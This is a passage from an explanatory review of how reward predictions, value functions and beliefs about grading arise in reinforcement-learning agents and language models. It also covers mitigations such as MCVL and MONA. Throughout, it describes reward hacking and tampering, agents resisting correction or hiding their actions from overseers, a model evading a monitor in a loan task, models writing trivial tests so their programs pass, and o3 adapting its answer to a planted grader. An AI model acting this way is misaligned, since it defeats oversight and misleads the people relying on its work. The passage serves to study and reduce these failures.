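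Directions learned from trivia questions had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. A predictor that used only the text of the question did slightly better for five of the six models. But on questions about which country a city is in, the directions had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text-only predictor. The hidden state therefore held information about what each model knew that carried over to a new subject better than the text-only predictor did.

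When a model replied that it didn't know, its hidden state usually lay at the low end of the direction, below those for wrong answers. This fits the idea that abstaining requires an estimate of success, but it is only a correlation, so the estimate may not have caused the reply. The directions learned from trivia questions worked poorly on the school maths problems of GSM8K, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.60. Directions learned from narrower sets of questions often had little in common, so some of them probably reflected cues specific to one dataset.

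Probes trained on maths questions do better on maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes, which generally beat predictors based on question length or word counts. On competition problems with difficulty ratings from human students, probes could read the human ratings from the hidden state more accurately than they could read the model's own success rate. Even so, a probe for the model's success predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. A value function should behave like this, because the value of a question depends on the policy that answers it.

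The success probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. With more reasoning, success may depend more on what the model works out along the way, which isn't yet in the hidden state when the question ends. A more flexible probe reached an AUC of 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden state probably still contained some information that the linear probe couldn't extract. But on the competition problems, the flexible probe did worse than the linear one.

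An outside program can use these predictions whether or not the model itself does. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each question to one of several models, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on MATH at up to 70% lower cost.

A critic has a harder task than ranking questions, because it also has to tell which attempts at the same question are going well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on partial answers from a model that passes its hidden state through the same layers several times. Overall, a probe on the hidden state predicted success clearly better than a text-only reader, by 0.131. Between attempts at the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the text-only reader 0.611, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the probe's clear advantage therefore came from telling questions apart.

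In the same work, a probe could read information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The probe was trained to predict which multiple-choice option the model would give. In 155 cases where the model answered incorrectly, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual answer only 17% of the time.

### TD errors in games that a model learns from its prompt

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for a different kind of prediction. They gave Llama 3 70B simple games as text, with earlier moves and rewards included in the prompt. The model's weights stayed fixed, so any learning had to happen through the hidden states as the prompt grew longer.

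In one game, the large model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange. This first choice earned no points. The model then chose left or right again, this time for points. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A Q-learning model described the large model's choices better than a model that considered only immediate reward, and much better than one that only repeated past actions.

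To find out how the model did this, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared each feature with the TD errors of the Q-learning model. The best-matching feature was in the 34th of the model's 80 layers and had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors. Its activation jumped when the model got an unexpected reward or arrived in an unexpected place.

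A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and picking the best of many features tends to overstate the correlation. The interventions are stronger evidence. When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero, the model scored worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature in the same block that was least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

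In another task, the model read the moves of a separate Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next move. Its predictions were better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Four features in different blocks correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agent's TD errors. Setting these features to zero made the predictions significantly worse, while removing uncorrelated features made little difference.

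The last task had no reward. The model read a random walk among 15 named objects, each linked to four others, and predicted the next object. Its features had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors of an agent learning a successor representation, the table of expected future visits. Their correlation with a simple measure of surprise at the last step was only 0.18. Setting the best-matching feature to zero lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%; the best possible accuracy is 25%.

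These results are good evidence that a language model can do something like TD learning, and use it, without any training on reward. But the values it computes concern whatever the prompt describes. On the grid, they were the values of another agent, whose moves the model was predicting, and the last task had no reward to predict. The results don't show that the model predicts the reward its own developers would give it. Demircan and colleagues also tested only one model in depth and had to train new autoencoders for each task.

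### Value coordinates

Xu and colleagues looked for predictions of the model's own success. Their value probe is a small network that reads the hidden state of one layer and outputs V. They trained it by TD learning on the model's own answers, with a final reward of 1 or 0 and a γ just below 1, so V is close to the probability of success. They then ranked the hidden state's coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on each one and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe's AUC, measured before the answer began, hardly fell when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. They called the remaining coordinates value neurons, and found them in models from several families and on tasks that included coding and following instructions.

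Pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict success, but the others could contain the same information. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the top 1% of coordinates and check whether a new probe can still predict success from the other 99%.

The predictions were only moderately accurate. These are average AUCs over four models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (competition maths) and ARC (science questions), all before the answer began:

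| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value coordinates | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence that the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 |

An AUC of 0.67 means that in about a third of pairs, the question that the model failed got the higher score. The probe predicted success only slightly better than question length did, and for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues used the pruning level that gave the best AUC, which favours their method slightly. At the end of the answer, when the probe could use all of the model's reasoning, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

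They also searched for coordinates that track TD errors, and called them dopamine neurons after the brain cells that respond to errors in predicted reward. They had the model finish each answer several times from the end of each paragraph, to estimate how much that paragraph had changed the chance of success. They then trained a second probe to predict this change from the hidden state, using only paragraphs where the change was larger than 0.3.

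In the paper's examples, one coordinate in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Overall, predicted and estimated changes matched much less closely. Their rank correlation for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.281 across layers, and it fell to 0.152 when paragraphs with changes as small as 0.1 were included. Still, the probe from the best layer was useful as a process reward model. When it was used to choose among four candidates for each next paragraph, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

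### What happens when researchers zero the coordinates

To test whether the model needs its value coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero while a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved MATH500 problems. That is about 36 of 3,584 coordinates. Without any change, the model solved 75.2%. These are its accuracies after zeroing coordinates chosen in different ways:

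| Layer | Value coordinates | Random | From a next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe but learned to predict the next token instead of success. Wanda is a method for finding weights that a network doesn't need, based on both the weights and the activations they multiply.

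Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.2 percentage points and on ARC by 16.0. Accuracy changed much less on two tests of factual recall, rising 3.6 points on one and falling 3.0 on the other. Xu and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that the coordinates are specific to reward.

The coordinates clearly matter for solving maths problems, but zeroing them seems to do more damage than losing a reward prediction would. Dreamer's actor plays just as well without its critic. A language model that couldn't estimate its own success might check its work less or stop at the wrong time, but that seems unlikely to leave it solving only 1.2% of problems. Each coordinate usually carries many kinds of information, so zeroing it removes other information along with any prediction.

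Setting a coordinate to zero can also do harm merely because zero is an unusual value for it. Suppose a coordinate is 51 when the model is going to succeed and 49 when it is going to fail, so that a probe can predict success from it perfectly. Replacing the coordinate with its average of 50 would erase the prediction while changing the value by only 1. Setting it to zero also erases the prediction, but it changes the value by about 50, which gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

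The value used to replace a component's output can reverse a result. The blog post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a test on one layer of a small Gemma model. Setting the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to zero weakened a feature by 57%, but replacing the output with its average strengthened the feature by 7%. This is a single small experiment, but it shows why zeroing alone is weak evidence about what a component does.

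Xu and colleagues note that the value coordinates may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and that probes trained on different samples of answers may select different coordinates. In layer 3, accuracy fell by 27.0 points for the coordinates selected by Wanda and by 13.6 for those selected by largest weight, although neither method is designed to find predictions of success. However, size can't easily explain the whole effect. A selection procedure that favoured large coordinates should have picked similar ones for the next-token probe, but the two sets hardly overlapped. In layer 2, several other sets of unusually large or influential coordinates also had much less effect on accuracy than the value coordinates.

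The contrast with factual recall could also arise because recalling a fact takes a short answer, whereas a maths problem takes many steps. If zeroing added a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step, a three-step answer would avoid one 97% of the time, but a 100-step answer only 37% of the time. General damage would then look specific to reasoning. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates whose large values dominate comparisons between hidden states, did produce a smaller version of the same pattern, with accuracy falling by 11.4 points on GSM8K, 9.4 on MATH500 and 2.4 on ARC. A long task that doesn't depend on judging success would be a better comparison than factual recall.

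Reinforcement learning did not create the value coordinates. Developers trained two models from the same base model using different reinforcement learning methods, and each shared about 44% of its top 1% of coordinates with the base model, compared with 1% expected by chance. This fits the idea that training on text already produces estimates of success. But coordinates with unusually large activations might also survive further training, so the overlap doesn't show what the coordinates do.

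Xu and colleagues list these problems and, in the same passage, thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but they don't describe its results there.

### Changing the signal without destroying it

A better test of whether a model uses a reward prediction is to push its hidden state towards "going well" or "going badly" and see whether it behaves accordingly. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) did something close to this in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained language models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index, rewarding the models for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another.

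The researchers extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves from the trained models' hidden states. The two directions were almost exactly opposite. Adding the punishment direction to a model's hidden states during unrelated tasks made it describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and keep going back over its work. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave similar results, so the effects didn't come from the emoji themselves.

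The directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze. In *How's it going*, a summary of the work, Han reports that a model's position between the two directions tracked whether its answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already represented how well things were going relative to their goals, and that reinforcement learning used this representation.

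This is better evidence that the model uses the signal than the results of zeroing it, because the changes in behaviour fit the signal's apparent meaning. It makes sense for a model to express doubt and recheck its work when it represents an attempt as failing. But the signal may not be a prediction of reward. It also correlates with positive and negative emotions, and the effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns from examples without any reward. The signal could represent a general sense of good and bad that correlates with success.

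The experiments also don't show that the models pursue the signal. A model that rechecks its work when things seem to be going badly may be trying to solve the problem, not to raise the signal. When a reader asked whether the trained models saw themselves as seeking the rewarded emoji, Han replied that the results were unclear and probably null. Han also doubted that the models "liked" the emoji outside the maze, though nobody had tested this rigorously.

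Researchers could test whether a model pursues predicted reward by attaching a high predicted value to one of two equally good options and seeing whether the model starts to choose it, even if doing so makes it somewhat worse at the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that internal estimates of reward might help explain why some models adapt their behaviour to whoever is grading them, but they call this a hypothesis that needs direct testing.

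## Would an agent guided by its predictions seek or tamper with reward?

Suppose a robot has learned to put litter in a bin because a person rewarded it each time by pressing a button. If the robot is later left alone with the button and presses it instead of tidying, it is tampering with its reward. Whether it would do this depends on what training has led it to pursue, and researchers have argued about that mostly by reasoning from how the learning algorithms work.

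*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. This definition covers only behaviour, so a robot that presses the button and leaves the litter on the floor meets it even if nothing inside the robot represents reward.

### Reward as a cause of learning

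Turner argues that training with reward doesn't by itself produce an agent that seeks reward. In REINFORCE, the return only determines how much more likely an action becomes. The network doesn't receive the return as an input, and nothing in the update gives it an idea of reward to aim for. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the action. While the robot is tidying, that computation is probably about litter, so the robot learns to follow rules such as "if there is litter ahead, grab it".

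The update also uses only actions the robot has taken. If its policy presses the button once in a million steps and training lasts 100,000 steps, there is about a 90% chance that it never presses the button. If it never does, the reward for pressing has no effect on the weights, however large that reward is.

If the robot becomes capable enough to understand the button, it can predict that pressing will bring reward and that the reward will make it press again. For Turner, this is a reason not to press, because the robot's choices come from computations about tidying, and a robot that trains itself to press buttons will put away less litter. It might still want to control the button to stop people from changing its values, but it would do so to protect its tidying, not to get reward.

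A common objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that care about nothing else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when litter reaches the bin, training can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants litter in the bin. The coin experiments showed the same ambiguity between a coin and the end of a level.

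Turner also argues that designers shouldn't read a reward function as a ranking of outcomes. In reward shaping, for example, a designer may reward an intermediate step without considering it valuable in itself.

Turner allows for exceptions. If an agent already chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarding, reward will strengthen that habit. An agent that presses the button by chance early in training will also become more likely to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but not mainly about it. A note added in 2023 limits the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner argues from the learning rule and from analogies with people and evolution, not from experiments.

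### When learning leads to the button

An agent that explores everything will learn to press the button. Suppose the robot takes ten steps to bin each piece of litter and gets a reward of 1 for each piece, while the button is two steps away and gives a reward of 1 for every step spent pressing it. At γ = 0.9, tidying forever is worth about 0.59, and going to the button and pressing it forever is worth 8.1. The convergence theorems for tabular Q-learning imply that this robot would end up pressing the button. It would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, although its table holds only numbers for actions.

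Turner accepts such theorems but argues that their conditions don't hold outside small problems. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so its designers can't let it explore fully. People don't explore fully either. Many have never taken a drug they would find extremely rewarding, and nothing in how they learn forces them to try it.

Paul Christiano, in the comments on the essay, doubted that incomplete exploration is enough. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they should earn reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so training will favour it over time unless reward and completion match perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that human ratings rarely match task completion perfectly, because a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied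 that this slight advantage may not lead training to produce an agent that seeks reward. Early in training, while reward and task completion still coincide, the agent may come to want to complete the task, and other features of the training method may favour a policy that earns slightly less.

This dispute is partly about how often reward and task must differ in training to affect what an agent learns. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels made agents much less likely to ignore it, so even rare differences can change behaviour. But learning to look for a different object in a game is a smaller change than learning to reason about a rater.

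Some agents seek reward because their designers built them to. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run in full, always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Turner agrees that it would take control of its own reward, but sees no evidence that real training produces anything like it. In the comments, Jacob Cannell raised a more practical case, arguing that an agent able to foresee how a reward would change its later behaviour must have a predictive model, which it would normally use to get more reward. Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain, so an agent could foresee such a change and avoid it.

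Whether a planner that adds up predicted rewards would seek or tamper with reward depends on which feature its reward predictor relies on. In the robot's training, every reward came after litter had been put in the bin and the button had been pressed. The planner would go to the button only if its predictor had learned to link reward to the press.

Developers also select among training methods, usually keeping those whose agents earn the most reward. Over time, this may lead them to methods whose agents collect more of the available reward. But as with selection within training, developers also select for whatever accompanies reward on their tests. A developer who saw a robot pressing its own reward button would treat it as a failure, so this selection favours tampering mainly where developers can't distinguish it from success.

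### Plans judged by learned values

Turner's argument is about policies that stop changing when training ends, whereas *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers agents that never stop learning. These agents plan with a model of the world, judge each plan by a learned value function, and keep updating that function by TD learning or something similar. Byrnes believes the human brain works roughly like this and that powerful AI may do so in future, though nobody has yet built the full version.

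Such an agent decides using only its current learned values. The reward arrives after it has carried out its plan, and changes the values it will use next time. Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to a tidy room and −0.5 to pressing the button, which it associates with leaving a mess. It won't choose to press. But if it presses the button by accident, gets a reward of 5 and the episode ends, the TD error is 5.5. With α = 0.1, the value of pressing rises to 0.05. It reaches 0.99 after three accidents and 1.39 after four. Pressing is then worth more to the robot than a tidy room, so from then on it presses on purpose.

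A robot that foresaw this could keep away from the button. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes compares it to people who never try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they act on their current values, which are against taking it. Someone with a drinking problem may even change the reward by taking disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant.

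Whether a designer should welcome this depends on the values the agent is protecting. A robot that likes tidy rooms has a reason to avoid rewards that would make it like something else, but a robot that has learned to like the wrong thing has the same reason to avoid correction. If it can edit its own code, it could prevent correction by setting its learning rate to zero. Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to resist changes to those goals by default, since an agent that stops wanting a result is less likely to bring it about. But people often welcome the way their wishes change with age, so this resistance isn't inevitable.

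Learned values can also lead an agent to favour tampering before it has tried it. If an agent's rewards have always followed high ratings, it may assign a high value to a plan for altering the ratings. If the plan earns no reward, a negative TD error will lower its value afterwards. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or to copy the agent onto another computer.

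The designer therefore has to decide how long reward should keep shaping the agent's values. More updates bring the values closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. With fewer updates, the agent keeps whatever it learned first, which may depend on the order of its training or the random seed, and it may apply an idea such as "helpfulness" strangely in new situations. Stopping early is an unreliable compromise because the agent may learn an unwanted version of a value first. Byrnes gives the example of honesty. People react when they notice deception, so "don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people".

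Byrnes suggests that evolution partly solved this problem by having the brain adjust its sense of who deserves sympathy mainly when other people are present. This would keep people from unlearning sympathy when they profit from harm to someone far away. A reader objected that for most of history people showed little compassion for slaves they saw every day, and that much of morality comes from culture instead of instinct.

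### The dispute over the "era of experience"

Byrnes's 2025 essay on experience was a reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable things such as exam results, profit or energy use. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The network would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning.

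Byrnes objects that an agent can raise each of these measurements in ways the user wouldn't want. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever marks the exam. Letting the network adjust the reward by choosing weights for, say, 100 measurements doesn't help if every choice makes some harmful plan the best one, however clever the method of choosing. User feedback is one more measurement, and an agent could raise it by pressuring the user.

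Silver said in a podcast that a system sensitive to human distress would change its behaviour once it began to upset people, but he acknowledged that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes agrees that developers can correct agents today by watching what they do, switching them off and changing the reward. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat this correction as an obstacle to plan around, for example by hiding what it is doing.

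One commenter on the essay suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build very capable agents, in which case the solution would arrive in time. Byrnes expected developers to fix the failures they could see through the usual cycle of testing and repair, so agents could become more capable while hidden failures remained.

Putting a step counter in a paint shaker would maximise the reward function, but in Byrnes's own account of planning, the agent judges plans by its learned values. An agent that has never shaken a step counter may not value doing so. Byrnes answers that TD updates keep pushing the values towards the reward function wherever the agent goes. How far they push the values depends on how much the agent explores, which was also the main point of dispute over Turner's essay.

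The examples show that Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't guarantee an agent that does what its users want. They support less strongly Byrnes's claim that such agents would by default be indifferent to whether people live or die. That claim also depends on an argument that concern for others comes from specific human drives, which these agents would lack. Byrnes excludes the chatbots of the time because, he argues, they took most of their behaviour from human text. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

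### Judging a change by current values

A person who avoids a drug to prevent addiction is judging a change in their values by the values they have now. In an artificial agent, researchers call this current-utility optimisation. Suppose the litter robot could rewrite its reward rule so that every step pays 1. Over the next 100 steps, ignoring discounting, its two options look like this:

| Option | Litter binned | Reward under the rule in force afterwards | Reward under the present rule |
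|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tidying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the rule | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose an agent that is rewarded for tidying can rewrite its reward rule to give itself more reward. If it judges each possible future by the reward it would receive there, it will prefer to rewrite the rule. If it judges both futures by its present rule, it will keep tidying, even if it correctly predicts that the new rule would give it more reward.

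*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a philosophical argument. It treats a reward signal as evidence about how valuable something is, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away something is. On this view, pressing a button to produce the signal creates misleading evidence, and a rational agent that knew this would ignore that evidence. Ordinary TD learning doesn't distinguish misleading rewards from others, so it would raise the value of pressing after every reward, as in the robot's four accidents. A designer would have to add something that recognises misleading rewards.

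*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) traces current-utility optimisation through two decades of theory, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 description of a machine that would rewrite its own code only after proving the change beneficial by its current objective. The paper's method, MCVL, applies the idea to standard agents that learn value functions from stored experience.

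### An agent that chooses what to learn from

MCVL treats each new step of experience as a possible change to the agent's values. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step and compares the reward with the prediction of its reward model, a network trained to predict the reward for each step. If the two are close, the agent stores the step and learns from it as usual.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One trains only on the existing memory, while the other also trains on the new step.
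3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the original agent's reward model and value function, which it keeps frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the new step only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

The score is the n-step planning sum from the first section, with rewards from the reward model.

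In the box-moving example, the agent moves up and down and steps on arrows that push a box in the same direction. It is supposed to move the box up, and it first learns to do this in a safe version of the game. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives a reward of 5. The agent can get the most reward by returning to this cell repeatedly, but this pushes the box down.

The first time the agent gets the 5, its reward model has predicted a different reward, which triggers the check. The copy that trains on this step learns to go back to the cell. The frozen reward model hasn't learned about the 5, so it gives the copy's policy a low score for pushing the box the wrong way, and MCVL discards the step. In another version, the 5 lies at the top and doesn't interfere with moving the box up. There MCVL accepts every step, including those with the unexpected 5, and learns the best policy.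 A simpler rule that discarded every step with a surprising reward also discarded useful experience and never reached the best performance.

The check depends on training the copies for long enough. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time one update changed the agent's behaviour, its value function and reward model already favoured the hack.

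They tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each:

| Task | Intended result | Unintended source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Push the box up | A cell that pays 5 for behaviour that pushes it down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Crossing it when there is no supervisor to penalise it |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
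| Rocks and Diamonds | Move diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | A switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed, which inflates a sensor reading |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Running with its front close to the ground, which misleads a sensor |

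The standard agents learned to exploit the unintended rewards. In all seven tasks, MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of an "Oracle", a standard agent trained on the correct reward.

But a much simpler method did almost as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions instead of the real rewards, with no check on new steps. This method is a crude form of current-utility optimisation, since the agent keeps using its original reward predictions. It matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor it failed badly, and nine of its ten runs did worse than the Oracle's worst run. In the remaining task, Tomato Watering, the comparison wasn't fair because MCVL had extra information. The evidence that the accept-or-reject check adds something therefore comes mainly from Absent Supervisor.

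### The 2ε guarantee and its conditions

Opryshko and colleagues also proved what the check guarantees if the scores are accurate enough. Suppose the score of each copy differs from its true expected return by at most ε. Then:

- MCVL rejects any step that would make the trained copy worse than the other by more than 2ε.
- It never rejects a step that would make the trained copy better by more than 2ε.
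- If it accepts a step, the trained copy is worse by at most 2ε.

The 2 appears because one copy's score can be too low while the other's is too high. With ε = 3, a copy truly worth 10 scores at least 7 and one worth 3 scores at most 6, so the check always identifies the better one. If the copies are worth 10 and 5, their scores could be 7 and 8, and the check might choose the worse one. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't limit the total of many small losses.

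The error ε depends on the reward model's largest error per step, ε_R, and the value function's largest error, ε_Q:

ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

Most of the gridworlds used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which gives about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. If the reward model were wrong by up to 0.1 per step, this would allow a loss of about 3.1 before counting any error in the value function. Rewards lay between −1 and 1, so no return could exceed 20. The errors may matter less in practice, because the same networks score both copies and many of their mistakes cancel.

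MCVL also needs starting data without any hacking. With no initial training, it behaved like the standard agent. In Box Moving, 300 steps in the safe version were enough for all ten seeds. The researchers made safe versions of the gridworlds by removing the hack, which a designer can do only if the hack is already known. In the control tasks, random movements provided suitable data because they almost never triggered the hack. If the rewards in the starting data already favour the wrong behaviour, as in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to collect boosts instead of following the course, the check will preserve that behaviour.

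The extra computation made training take between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long in the control tasks.

The check can also fail if the agent's world model doesn't distinguish the hack's results from real success. In Tomato Watering, a model that predicted what the agent would see would show watered tomatoes after the agent picked up the bucket, so the hacking copy would get a high score. MCVL avoided the hack only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked whether the tomatoes were actually watered. In the other tasks, the main experiments scored the copies using the environment's true rules, though a learned model also worked in Box Moving. The check also became less consistent in an unfamiliar scene, when the researchers increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change.

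### Removing the incentive to prepare a hack

MCVL relies on the agent's earlier values to recognise a hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on a human or automated overseer and change how far back reward can reach. In ordinary training, a later reward strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to prepare a hack in one step and profit from it in another. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

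immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. It partly serves as a value function, but the prediction comes from the overseer instead of the agent's own later rewards.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, worked on programming problems in two steps, first writing tests for a program and then writing the program. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed.

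Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, while the program passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is 1.4 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for the program doesn't affect training on the first step, so both kinds of test earn 0.9 there.

Over ten seeds, ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and programs that passed them. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and models trained with each tried the hack during training. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the results may not carry over exactly to normal training. In a second two-step task, on loan decisions, ordinary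 training led the model to evade a monitor, while MONA did not.

The third experiment used a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent got a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first block going in. The agent could get both blocks into the hole by pushing one in front of the camera, which gave a higher total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but a MONA agent pushed in a single block as intended.

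The approval in this experiment came from the value function of a policy that didn't hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but it hacked again when it planned too far ahead. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning length at which the agent did well without hacking.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer basing approval on a prediction of the result rather than on the observed result. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. Hacking returned because the model learned to influence the copy. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and rewarded the first step for it, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

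MONA also reduces performance, because it can teach only strategies whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. MONA probably wouldn't have taught it, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Byrnes considers the method too limiting because general intelligence probably requires long-term goals, but agrees that plans people can't understand are dangerous.

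MONA doesn't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Similarly, if pressing the litter robot's button produces reward immediately, the robot has as much reason to press it under MONA as under ordinary training, unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the reward. MCVL could reject the experience of pressing the button, provided the robot had already learned to value tidying. But if the robot first had to steal a key or cover a camera, MONA would remove the incentive for that preparation, even if the overseer had never thought of the button.

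## Do language models act on the reward they expect?

A deployed language model usually receives no reward, but it may have learned a lot about how graders score answers and may act on that knowledge. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a checking program or reward model in training, a test's scoring program, or a monitor in deployment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which researchers asked a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

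*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on this work, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model has stored and uses. A reward-seeker needs some idea of reward, unlike Turner's "reward optimizer" from the previous section. The definition leaves open whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other goal, for example by giving developers no reason to retrain it.

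### How a belief about grading differs from a value function

A value function predicts how much reward is still to come. For a half-written program, it might give a 30% chance of passing the tests. A belief about grading concerns what earns the reward, for example that the grader runs the tests and ignores the comments. Such a belief is closer to a reward model, except that a language model can acquire it just by reading.

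A language model that finds a marking scheme in its prompt can follow it immediately, whereas a critic's predictions change only through further training. The model can work out which answer would score well, much as a planner works out the value of a route from what it knows about the rewards. This doesn't require a critic, a TD error or the internal signals of success described in the section on hidden states, though a model might use those signals to judge whether an answer will satisfy the grader.

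A belief about grading, like a stored value, can persist after the reward is gone. A model that expects a grader will write for one even if nobody is scoring it, and if its weights are frozen, the lack of reward won't correct the mistake.

### Why ordinary tests can't detect it

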